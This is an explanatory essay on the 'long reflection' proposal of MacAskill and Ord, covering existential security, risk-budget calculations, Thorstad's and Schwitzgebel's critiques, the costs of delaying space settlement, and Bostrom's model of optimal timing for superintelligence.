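# The Long Reflection and the Existential Security It Requires

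## The proposal to reach safety first and reflect before acting

The long reflection is a proposal that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that would end it or cripple it for good, and then spend centuries or more working out what is ultimately of value. Humanity would put off irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, until after that reflection. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea in interviews and books between 2018 and 2022. Both helped to found effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

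### Ord's three phases

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is mainly about threats to humanity's future. Its seventh chapter introduces the long reflection as the second phase of a three-phase strategy, after reaching existential security and before achieving our potential. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes Ord's description of existential security as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low".

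On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, Ord explained the order of the phases by comparing humanity to people in a burning building (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). They put out the fires, then fit alarms and sprinklers, and only then ask what they want to do with the building. Ord called this the ordinary means-ends reasoning of a well-organised agent. He was treating humanity as a whole, including every past and future generation, as that agent, a viewpoint he calls the "perspective of humanity". He granted that real people are not coordinated in this way and would fight over the steps.

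On this account, only security is urgent. Later generations can work out what an ideal world would look like, but they cannot prevent a catastrophe that has already happened. Ord concludes, in a passage quoted by a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: "This is the task of our time. The rest can wait." He does not object to people starting the reflection now, but he thinks work on security comes first.

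### The basic terms

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such an event. Extinction is the clearest case. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord gave two others, a collapse that reduces people to foraging forever and a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world and that nobody can overthrow. In the book he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

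In the 80,000 Hours interview, Arden Koehler raised a difficult case for the definition, in which humanity survives but makes a poor choice about what to do with its future. Ord replied that he would not call this an existential catastrophe, so long as people could have turned back at any point. They would have wasted their potential but not lost it. *The Precipice* does count a poor choice as an existential catastrophe if it is irreversible and leaves civilisation intact but stuck in a form with little or no value. The long reflection is meant to guard against both outcomes.

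Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world, such as the values of the people in power, has far fewer possible long-run outcomes.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about facts. MacAskill explained it to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, using the example of a glass of beer. If the beer is 99 percent likely to be delicious and 1 percent likely to be poisoned, a sensible person doesn't drink it, because being poisoned is much worse than a delicious beer is good. People routinely reason this way about facts, but MacAskill complained that in ethics they behave more like football fans, picking a favourite theory and then acting as though it were certain. He thinks the history of ethics should make them less certain. Aristotle was brilliant, morally serious and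 ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery. It would be surprising if people today held no moral views that were as badly mistaken.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the textbook case from economics, a planner who faces an irreversible decision and expects useful information soon does better to wait. MacAskill applied this idea to ethics as "moral option value", where people wait for a better understanding of right and wrong.

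### From podcast to book

That interview, from January 2018, is the earliest of the main sources for the long reflection. In it, MacAskill reasoned that people with different values want different futures and so cannot agree on a purpose for civilisation, but they might still agree on a halfway point. He suggested a world in which the risk of extinction is "basically zero", technology and intelligence are far beyond the present level, and people hold off from settling the stars for tens of thousands of years while they study what is of value. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years.

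MacAskill wanted as little lock-in as possible during the long reflection, even in the method of inquiry. He thought people should not commit to one way of doing moral philosophy, but only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. Robert Wiblin asked whether the plan was to hand whole planets over to academic philosophers. MacAskill admitted that the conclusion looks self-serving coming from a moral philosopher. But he thought that anyone who rejects it must deny either that moral uncertainty deserves to be taken seriously or that moral philosophy can make at least some progress.

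Later that year he returned to the subject in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. MacAskill separated three problems that people often group together as alignment: getting an AI to carry out its user's wishes, getting AI to serve the combined wishes of a society, and finding out what a society ought to aim at. About the last he said that "the key thing is to punt it", that is, to reach a position where people can take as long as they need. This time he suggested perhaps a million years. When the host asked how likely this was to happen, MacAskill declined to give a number but called it very unlikely. Billions of people in many nations rarely coordinate so carefully, though he mentioned the eradication of smallpox as an example of something similar. He thought deliberate effort could raise the odds.

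The proposal entered an academic research programme in February 2019, when the Global Priorities Institute published *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019). The institute was an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good. In a later edition of the agenda, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues define the long reflection in one sentence, then pose as open questions whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation that would warrant one and, if so, how to implement it. They also raise a worry from economics that a planner who leaves a decision to later, better-informed people may find that those people have different values.

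Little else on the subject was public. In March 2020 a forum writer using the name MichaelA searched for everything available and published the results as *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). The post consists largely of extracts from the two MacAskill interviews, the agenda's paragraph, and a critical passage by the researcher Lukas Gloor on option value. The 2019 agenda had also cited Gregory Lewis's paper "The not-so-Long Reflection?", but according to a commenter it was still an unpublished draft some months earlier. *The Precipice*, also published in March 2020, was the first book to discuss the idea, with much of the discussion in endnotes. MacAskill returned to the long reflection in *What We Owe the Future*, which he discussed with 80,000 Hours (2022) on its release in August 2022.

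### How the versions differ

| Version | Length | Who reflects | What the reflection must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill to Wiblin and Harris, 2018 | Tens of thousands of years | Perhaps ten billion people, with much greater intelligence than now | An account of what is of value, or a compromise where questions stay unresolved |
| MacAskill to the Future of Life Institute, 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Very well-informed people, with AI systems supplying arguments | An answer to where society ought to go, probably short of certainty |
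| Greaves and colleagues | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Human civilisation, perhaps with improved cognitive ability | What is ultimately of value |
| Ord, as quoted by MichaelA | Centuries or more, and longer for the settlement of other galaxies | Whoever wishes to join a public conversation | Ultimately a final answer, but before each irreversible step only enough confidence in the broad shape of the aim |

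The proposed lengths run from a few centuries to a million years, and none rests on an estimate of how much work ethics requires. Ord calls his figure a guess. MacAskill based his figures on how much time humanity could spare. He argued that ten thousand years is nothing if civilisation may last for billions, and compared the delay to a person thinking for a while before choosing a career. Wiblin added that a person should spend at least 0.1 percent of the whole time on such a choice. Ten thousand years is only 0.001 percent of a billion years, while 0.1 percent would be a million years, which is also the figure MacAskill used later in 2018. This reasoning shows that a long delay would take up little of humanity's future, but it gives no reason to think that the questions need ten thousand years or could be answered in that time.

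A more important difference in practice is how much the reflection must settle before people act. In MacAskill's first sketch, people study what is valuable before they really try to build civilisation in any particular direction. Ord's version lets thinking and acting overlap. The ultimate aim is a final answer to which future is best for humanity, but Ord writes that "we would not need to fully complete this process before moving forward". People need to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aim before each bold step that might be irreversible. A step with modest consequences could then go ahead after modest reflection, while settling other galaxies, a project of millions of years, would justify a much longer wait. This standard is more workable than a finished theory of ethics, but somebody has to judge when confidence is sufficient. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical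 Reviews takes Ord's answer to be that deciding what counts as enough certainty or consensus is part of the reflection.

MacAskill did not expect certainty either. He accepted that some fundamental questions might never be resolved. In that case, he said, one part of civilisation might pursue art and human flourishing while another pursued states of pure bliss, since the universe is a big place.

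The image of ten billion people debating has caused some confusion about who would take part. One reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could get all of humanity to work on philosophy when many people have no interest in it. MichaelA replied that Ord did not intend this and that MacAskill probably did not either. The ten billion might be the people in a larger population who are suited to the work, or might include everyone who contributes indirectly by keeping the economy going. MichaelA also suspected that the reflection would take less than ten thousand years. Ord told Fitch that many people would have other projects, and that the reflection would be a public conversation for those who wanted to join it. Participants would discuss how to govern a growing number of planets, whether humans should keep certain qualities in common or change in many directions, and whether separate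 civilisations would need a constitution to prevent war between them.

Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for several centuries and across many fields while ordinary life went on. He uses the comparison to answer the suspicion that everything else would stop, and it does that well, but it is an incomplete model of the whole proposal. Nobody planned the Renaissance or had to refrain from anything for the sake of its conclusions, whereas people who could settle the stars would be asked to wait during the long reflection.

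The conversation would also have to be much better than the ones people have now. Koehler suggested to Ord that the largest public conversation today is politics, which is tribal and often bad at finding things out. Ord agreed that political discourse is "very poor". He told Wiblin and colleagues that participants in the reflection would have to try to track the truth and should seek a consensus that one would expect people in a thousand years to agree with. It would not be enough to reach a truce that merely reflects who holds power when the fighting stops, or to have a friendly discussion that avoids hurting feelings but teaches nobody anything. If there turns out to be no correct moral theory, and people's basic preferences conflict, Ord would settle for the best compromise they can reach.

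Nobody can run the thousand-year test in advance, so it works as an aspiration but not as a way to know when the reflection is finished. Ord's grounds for hope are modest. Philosophers and other writers already discuss what an ideal future might be, and hardly anyone fights over the subject, because nobody can yet put the answers into effect. He expects a quiet period in which careful discussion is possible, but accepts that the fighting may begin once people realise they could act on the results.

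### Differences from a technology pause and from delegation to AI

A pause stops work on one technology, whereas the long reflection would postpone irreversible choices of every kind and let most technology advance. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, Ord recommended against even trying to slow technological progress and preferred to work on improving humanity's wisdom.

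The proposal also differs from telling a very capable AI to find out what is right and then do it. In 2018 MacAskill called that "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off humanity's options, though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths for such a system to find. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences that bear on moral questions. People would make the judgments themselves or hand them over only gradually, perhaps over a very long time.

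## What existential security means and how low the risk must be

Existential security means that the chance of an existential catastrophe ever happening is low. A low chance in each century is not enough, because small chances add up over a long future. Ord does not ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible to reach and perhaps harmful to pursue. People with different values may disagree about which outcomes count as catastrophes, but the chances add up in the same way whichever outcomes they count.

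Ord divides the work into preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving it means getting out of immediate danger, through direct work on the most pressing risks and near-term changes to norms and institutions. Protecting it means building lasting safeguards, so that it becomes "almost impossible to fail". Preserving lowers the part of the total risk that falls in the next few decades, and protecting lowers the rest. People can do both at once, and Ord does not think they need to foresee every future danger, so long as humanity takes each new one seriously from the start. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that humanity was still mainly dealing with immediate dangers. He thought that norms, treaties and institutions for the longer run could make substantial progress over a few decades.

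### The risk budget

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes "a strict risk budget over our entire future". The risk we take in each century permanently uses up part of it.

To make this exact, let r₁ be the risk in the first century, r₂ the risk in the second century if humanity gets through the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then

P(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If the risk per century stays at a constant level r, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero however small r is. Ord's example is a risk of 1% a century. At that level, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/r, or 100 centuries, and the chance of having survived drops below one half after 69. Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so another 100 would add only 5% to its history.

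Ord then supposes that the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is now

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90.46%

This infinite product stays above zero because the risks have a finite sum. They form a geometric series that adds up to 1% / (1 − 0.9) = 10%. Humanity can fail in a given century only if it has survived until then, so the chance of failing in that century is at most that century's risk. The total chance of failing is therefore at most 10%, and the chance of surviving forever is at least 90%. In general, as long as no century brings certain ruin, the product stays above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

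So the budget limits the sum of the risks over time, and falling risk is neither enough to meet it nor always necessary. Suppose the risk were 1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The risk would keep falling, but the sum would grow without limit, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain (though the chance of surviving the first million centuries would still be about 87%). A constant risk can be low enough if the future has an end. If nothing could outlast the death of the last stars in, say, a trillion years, a steady risk of one in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1%.

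### How safe a long reflection would have to be

Surviving a reflection of limited length is easier than surviving forever. If the risk is constant, a 90% chance of surviving a reflection of n centuries requires a risk per century of at most 1 − 0.9^(1/n), or roughly 10.5% divided by n. The table gives the chance of survival at several levels of risk.

| Constant risk per century | 500 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
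|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 40% | About 1 in 80 million | Practically zero |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.995% | 99.9% | 90% |

Ord calls a risk of 1% a century an "excellent start", but at that rate a 10,000-year reflection would probably end in catastrophe before it reached a conclusion. A 90% chance of finishing requires a risk of about 0.1% a century, or about 0.001% for the million years that MacAskill once suggested. Even 90% is not very safe, since it leaves a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and a 99% chance would require risks about ten times lower. Ord's own minimum of a few centuries is much less demanding.

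These figures show that the proposed lengths of the reflection require very different degrees of safety. They do not measure how much risk waiting adds, because a civilisation that skipped the reflection would also face dangers.

A reflection lasting a million years would need defences against natural disasters as well as human-made ones. On Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord put the natural risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and the like at about one in 10,000 a century. That is low enough for a reflection of 10,000 years, but over a million years it leaves only a 37% chance of survival, even if humanity has removed every danger of its own making.

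Ord's estimate of natural risk is better supported than most numbers in this field. Ord (2020) points out in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves…* that humans would almost certainly not have lasted 2,000 centuries if nature had posed a risk of even 1% a century, since the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. This reasoning could be biased because only survivors can look back at their own record, but Ord said on the podcast that other species offer a check, since they typically last about 10,000 centuries.

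### How far away that level is

No such record exists for the dangers that people create. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe in the hundred years after 2020 is a judgment, and most of the risk comes from two sources. He gave one in ten for AI whose goals conflict with human interests and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, compared with one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He put the risk over the twentieth century at about 1%.

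At the present risk of one in six per century, humanity would last six centuries on average. The risk would have to fall about 160-fold to give a 10,000-year reflection a 90% chance of finishing, and about 16,000-fold for a million-year one. A slow decline from the present level would not be enough. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, as in Ord's example, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be only about 17%. Most of the risk would come in the first few centuries, so humanity has to reduce it quickly before a gradual decline can keep it safe.

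In the 2024 talk, Ord revisited his estimates but gave no new figures. He said he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". He thought climate risk had gone down, partly because emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range of scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord noted that cutting emissions makes the future safer, whereas the narrower range means the danger was always smaller than scientists had thought.

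Nuclear risk had gone up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, a new arms race looked likely, and funding for work on arms reduction had collapsed. Progress on pandemics was mixed. Covid vaccines were ready within a year, but spending on defences against the next outbreak was disappointing. Developments in AI were also mixed. Ord took some comfort that language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text and were not inherently agents pursuing goals, but he worried about the race between the largest technology companies.

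Part of that comfort had faded by November 2025, when Ord said in the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that newer training methods had made the systems more like agents again. In his book, he had called the case for AI risk the most speculative of those he covered, but he now described it as "certainly less speculative". In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, though he could not rule out its arriving within nine months. On that timetable, much of the largest risk on Ord's list would come in the next couple of decades.

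### Whether risk will ever fall so far

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the view that risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Ord's strategy depends on this hypothesis because, without the drop, a long reflection would be unlikely to reach its end.

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case for doubting the hypothesis. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he developed the argument in a later journal article, *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest version every century of human existence has the same value v, the risk r never changes, and a catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then

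V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by some fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all those after it. Multiplying the two gives a gain of fv, which doesn't depend on r. Eliminating this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of human existence, whether that risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes a catastrophe this century more likely, but if later centuries are just as dangerous, it also shortens the expected future that people save by preventing one.

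A lasting cut in existential risk helps less than one might expect. If the risk were 20% per century and people reduced it by 90% in every century, the gain would be worth 45 centuries. The remaining 2% risk per century would still make catastrophe nearly certain in the long run.

Thorstad finds that the picture changes only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for N centuries and then drops to a safe level s. Almost all the value of cutting this century's risk by the fraction f now comes from the term

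f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

Reducing this century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety, and the value of that gain is the extra chance multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk afterward is 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries. The same cut is worth three centuries if the danger lasts twenty centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

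Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and one could defend a long reflection without it. But like that claim, a long reflection depends on risk falling early and steeply, and he doubts that anyone has given good reason to expect this. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise unless people learn to manage it.

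Ord thinks humanity as a whole can acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, even if individuals stay much as they are. Thorstad objects that Ord gives few details, and tries to work out how much such virtues could achieve. The largest countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a single world government would be responsible for at most twenty times as many people as they are. He concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to the people in charge. Even if that cut the risk twentyfold, from one in six per century to about 0.8%, a 10,000-year reflection would have only a 43% chance of finishing. But the calculation leaves out a good deal. For example, a united world might also end the arms races that create some of the risk, and that benefit need not be proportional to population.

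Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies grow richer, extra consumption improves people's lives less and people have more to lose, so societies should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector. Under certain conditions, the best allocation of resources drives risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Risk would rise at first and then fall, as some economists think pollution does when countries become wealthy.

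*High risk, low reward* raises several problems for this result. Those who fear engineered pandemics and AI think the danger comes from technology, and the proofs do not automatically hold if technology replaces consumption as the source of risk. Safety research can also create risks. A system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, and Ord himself has argued against developing one. Societies also fail to allocate resources in the best way, since each country would prefer others to pay for safety that everyone shares. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant suspected that the result depends mostly on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and quickly. If so, the model shows what would follow if safety research were that effective, but gives little reason to expect that it will be.

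*The Precipice* gives two more reasons to expect risk to fall. One is that some work protects many centuries at once, such as research into the dangers, or building a more patient culture or a lasting institution to manage the dangers. If each century's efforts permanently removed a tenth of the remaining risk, steady work would produce the decline in Ord's example. The other is that the number of new dangers may be limited, because humanity might reach a technological ceiling, after which no new inventions would bring new threats.

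A ceiling alone would not be enough, because it would prevent new dangers but leave the old ones, and even a small constant risk is eventually fatal. Ord's case therefore depends mostly on safeguards that last and accumulate. Thorstad asks whether institutions founded today, or their successors, could last for millions of years. A 10,000-year reflection would require less of them, but protection would still have to continue for about twice as long as writing has existed.

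The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people would keep up the caution this requires. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), a response to Ord's book, he supports work to prevent extinction but expects the risk to grow as more people gain the power to cause enormous harm. Greater cooperation might not help, because a closely connected society could come to depend on a single system whose failure would kill everyone, and cooperative groups tempt others to exploit them. Schwitzgebel imagines selfish groups that prosper by using a technology with a one-in-1,000 or one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying humanity, until it eventually does. Stopping them might require a war, which would also be dangerous.

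Schwitzgebel concludes that humanity could not survive a million years at a risk of one in 100 per century, and the arithmetic supports this. His examples are a weaker objection to a shorter reflection. An annual risk of one in 1,000 would almost certainly end a 10,000-year reflection early, but at one in a million the reflection would have a 99% chance of finishing.

Some of Schwitzgebel's readers thought he was too confident. One argued that, since he also considers the distant future very hard to predict, it was premature to rule out a stable and safe form of government that nobody has thought of. Schwitzgebel agreed that his argument might not be decisive on its own. He allowed that there might be a 1% chance of keeping risk permanently low, most plausibly because humanity had spread to stars so far apart that no single disaster could reach them all.

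Thorstad thinks space settlement could protect humanity from natural disasters fairly soon, but not from an engineered disease or a hostile AI that could travel between planets. Spreading far enough that distance might contain those dangers would take many millennia. According to *Against Longtermism*, Ord also thinks that settling the Solar System or a few nearby stars would not be enough. The long reflection would also postpone settling other stars, so humanity would have to make itself safe while still living around one star. That would require wisdom and lasting safeguards that Thorstad and Schwitzgebel doubt humanity will acquire. Thorstad sets aside another possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

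## The argument for delaying irreversible choices

If humanity becomes safe enough to last for many centuries, it could begin settling other stars at once, or it could wait. The argument for waiting has four premises.

1. People today probably hold some seriously mistaken moral views.
2. Reflection can correct some of these mistakes.
3. Humanity will face choices that it cannot undo, and moral mistakes could make those choices go badly.
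4. Delaying the choices costs little compared with what humanity can expect to gain by choosing better.
5. So humanity should delay them and reflect first.

The list leaves out the assumption that whoever makes the choices later will be willing and able to act on what they have learned from reflection. Lukas Gloor's objection to option value concerns this assumption.

### Moral mistakes and permanent choices

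MacAskill's main example for the first premise is Aristotle, who defended slavery by arguing that some people could not have good things in life without it. Evidently, intelligence, sincerity and confidence do not protect people from mistakes this large. In the interview extracts that MichaelA collected, MacAskill points out that people in the past were very sure of beliefs that now seem abominable.

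One could reply that the worst mistakes are behind us. But present disagreement supports the premise without any help from history. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks, among other things, how good it is to create new happy people. Some views imply that filling the galaxies with flourishing lives would be an enormous good. Others imply that it would add little, and that the main thing is to avoid spreading suffering. These views cannot all be right, and they give conflicting advice about settling the stars. Whichever is correct, many thoughtful people are wrong about one of the very choices that the long reflection would postpone. (Anyone who doubts that there are moral truths can take a mistake to be a view that its holder would give up after thinking it through.)

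Aristotle is an awkward example for the claim that reflection corrects mistakes, since he had thought about ethics longer and harder than almost anyone. In a July 2026 reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by the writer Wei Dai, Ord cited humanity's progress over the last three thousand years, during much of which only a tiny number of people were free to think about such things. How much of that progress came from reflection is disputed. The argument requires only an average improvement large enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting.

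Some choices, such as settling very distant galaxies, would be permanent. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that spacecraft travelling more than about 8 billion light years from Earth could never return or get a signal home, even at the speed of light, because the space between would be expanding too fast. Much shorter distances would also hinder coordination. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, in a passage reproduced in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, warns that if people settle space before reflecting together, the new civilisations could be so far apart that they can barely coordinate on any moral priority.

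A commenter on Dai's post compares two people who misjudge what they value. A student who trains for ten years to become a doctor and then hates the work can quit. But if someone who values happiness sent out machines to turn the whole universe into matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, they would have no chance to regret it, because the machines would convert their body too.

### What waiting costs

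One cost of waiting is physical. As space expands, distant galaxies move away until nothing sent from Earth could ever reach them. Ord calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. On a scale that factors out the expansion of space, the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so in proportion the volume shrinks three times as fast:

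3 × 1/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1/(5.5 billion) per year

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, which comes to about three galaxies a year. A delay of 10,000 years would lose about 30,000 galaxies, or 0.0002% of those within reach. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02%.

To set this against the benefits, let L be the fraction of the future's value that humanity loses by waiting, and let g be the expected proportional gain from choosing better afterwards. Delay pays if

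(1 − L)(1 + g) > 1

When L is small, this means g must exceed about L. Suppose, for example, that reflection had some chance of doubling the value of the future and otherwise made no difference. The table shows how large that chance would have to be, using Ord's figures for the galaxies lost and assuming that value is proportional to the number of galaxies.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Chance of doubling the future's value that would repay the delay |
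|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 1 in 4 |

Ord similarly thinks a year's delay would be worth it if it led to an improvement of one part in five billion in the speed of spacecraft, the chance of a successful launch, or the quality of what people went on to do in each galaxy. In *The Precipice*, he argues that the relative loss is what matters, though he admits that the receding galaxies might seem to call for "a desperate rush". In his reply to Dai, he said that the reflection should ideally take thousands of years, and gave millions of years as the upper limit before humanity starts to lose "appreciable fractions of the future". This fits his earlier figures, which imply that losing 1% would take about 50 million years.

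The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, had already compared the losses from delay with the benefits of safety, and his version makes the losses look far more alarming. He estimated how many people could be living around other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has perhaps 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers simulated the people instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Even on the lower estimate, a reflection of 10,000 years would forgo more than 10²⁴ lives.

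Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise the number of good lives should aim for safety rather than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would use up only a small part of that time, whereas a catastrophe would take all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. That fits a future of a billion years, of which ten million is 1%. A delay of 10,000 years would use up 0.001% of such a future, about five times as much as the loss of galaxies, and a delay of a million years would use up 0.1%.

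Even this may be too high, because Bostrom's count treats each year a star goes unused as a year's worth of lives lost, although most of the star's energy would still be there later. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes. If a future civilisation could extract a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, the starlight lost during the reflection would make little difference.

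Bostrom was defending delay for the sake of survival, while the long reflection would also delay for the sake of better values. The same arithmetic applies, because making the whole future 1% better is worth as much as making it 1% more likely to happen. The argument does not depend on extravagant claims about how much better a wiser civilisation would do. A forum essay, *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, points out that the case for working on reflection would be only slightly stronger if good reflection made the future infinitely better rather than ten times better. In the tenfold case, a civilisation that skipped the reflection would already miss 90% of the value it could have had, so in the infinite case it could lose only the remaining 10%.

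The figures for lost galaxies depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant density of dark energy keeps the expansion of space accelerating. If dark energy grew denser over time, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and Ord accepts that humanity might then have to be much less patient. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies people could reach. Current measurements favour the standard model without ruling out the alternatives.

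A more serious weakness is that the physical loss is so small that almost any other drawback of waiting would outweigh it. One such drawback is extra risk. If d is the chance of a catastrophe that happens only because humanity waited, delay is worthwhile only if g is greater than roughly L + d. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at one in 10,000 a century, which adds up to about 1% over 10,000 years. If spreading to other stars early would have removed most of that risk, waiting could lose up to 1% of the future's value, or about 5,000 times as much as the lost galaxies. Reflection could still be worthwhile, but the gain would have to be 1% rather than a few millionths.

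Discounting matters even more. The calculation treats a good life in the distant future as no less valuable than one today. If value instead shrank by 0.1% for each year of waiting, then after 10,000 years the future would be worth less than 0.005% of its original value, and reflection would have to make it more than 20,000 times better to compensate. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting when they evaluate moral goods, but people who accept it have a strong reason to reject the long reflection.

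The expected gain from reflection could also be negative, because a civilisation that waits might come to hold worse values than it started with. In that case, losing little by waiting would be no reason to wait. The calculation of what delay would lose refutes the argument that humanity must hurry before the galaxies disappear, but it doesn't show whether the people who finally choose would choose better than people would now.

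### The people who would die waiting

For people alive now, the main drawback of a long delay could be that they die before it ends. Person-affecting views hold that morality is mainly about how choices affect particular people, and stricter versions give no weight to creating additional happy people. Bostrom recognized in 2003 that such views would change his conclusion. On a person-affecting view, extinction would be terrible because it would cut perhaps forty years from the life of everyone alive, not because trillions of people would never be born. People who hold this view have to balance safety against speed, since technology that arrives too late cannot save anyone now living.

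More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what this balance might look like for AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom supposes that such an AI, if it went well, would lead to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that level of health, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 remaining years without it. If x is the chance that the AI immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

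(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Few people would accept a gamble like that. Bostrom also considers models in which extra years are worth less to people who already expect many, and these models lead to somewhat longer waits.

The more relevant question for the long reflection is how long to wait if waiting makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's basic model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. The best time to wait is

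t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

when this is positive, and otherwise no time at all. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula recommends waiting about nine years and then launching with a risk of about 19%. Another year would reduce the risk further, but would cost more life through ordinary deaths than it saved. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be longer if the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

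None of these delays comes close to the centuries that Ord proposes. If the long reflection postponed superintelligence, as Ord intends, and death rates stayed as they are, everyone now living would die long before it ended. On a strict person-affecting view, such a long wait would do more harm and lose almost all of its benefit. Different people would be born depending on whether humanity waited, so the people who had a better future would not be the ones who would otherwise have had a worse one.

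How far this counts against the long reflection depends on which technologies have to wait. The proposal would let most technology advance, including medicine. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that treatments would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might sensibly wait fifty years for a safer AI, because they would lose no more life over the whole wait than they now lose in ten years. But he thinks extremely long delays could be a mistake even in a world where nobody died, if life after superintelligence would be much better and people cared somewhat less about the distant future. Existing people would lose much less from a delay that applied only to settling other galaxies. Bostrom observed in 2003 that people gain little from more resources once they have met their basic needs, although he thought future technology might change that.

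Delay would also harm some people more than others. Healthy young people in rich countries have unusually little to lose by waiting, while old, sick and poor people have less time to wait and less to lose from a gamble. Bostrom therefore expects that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further.

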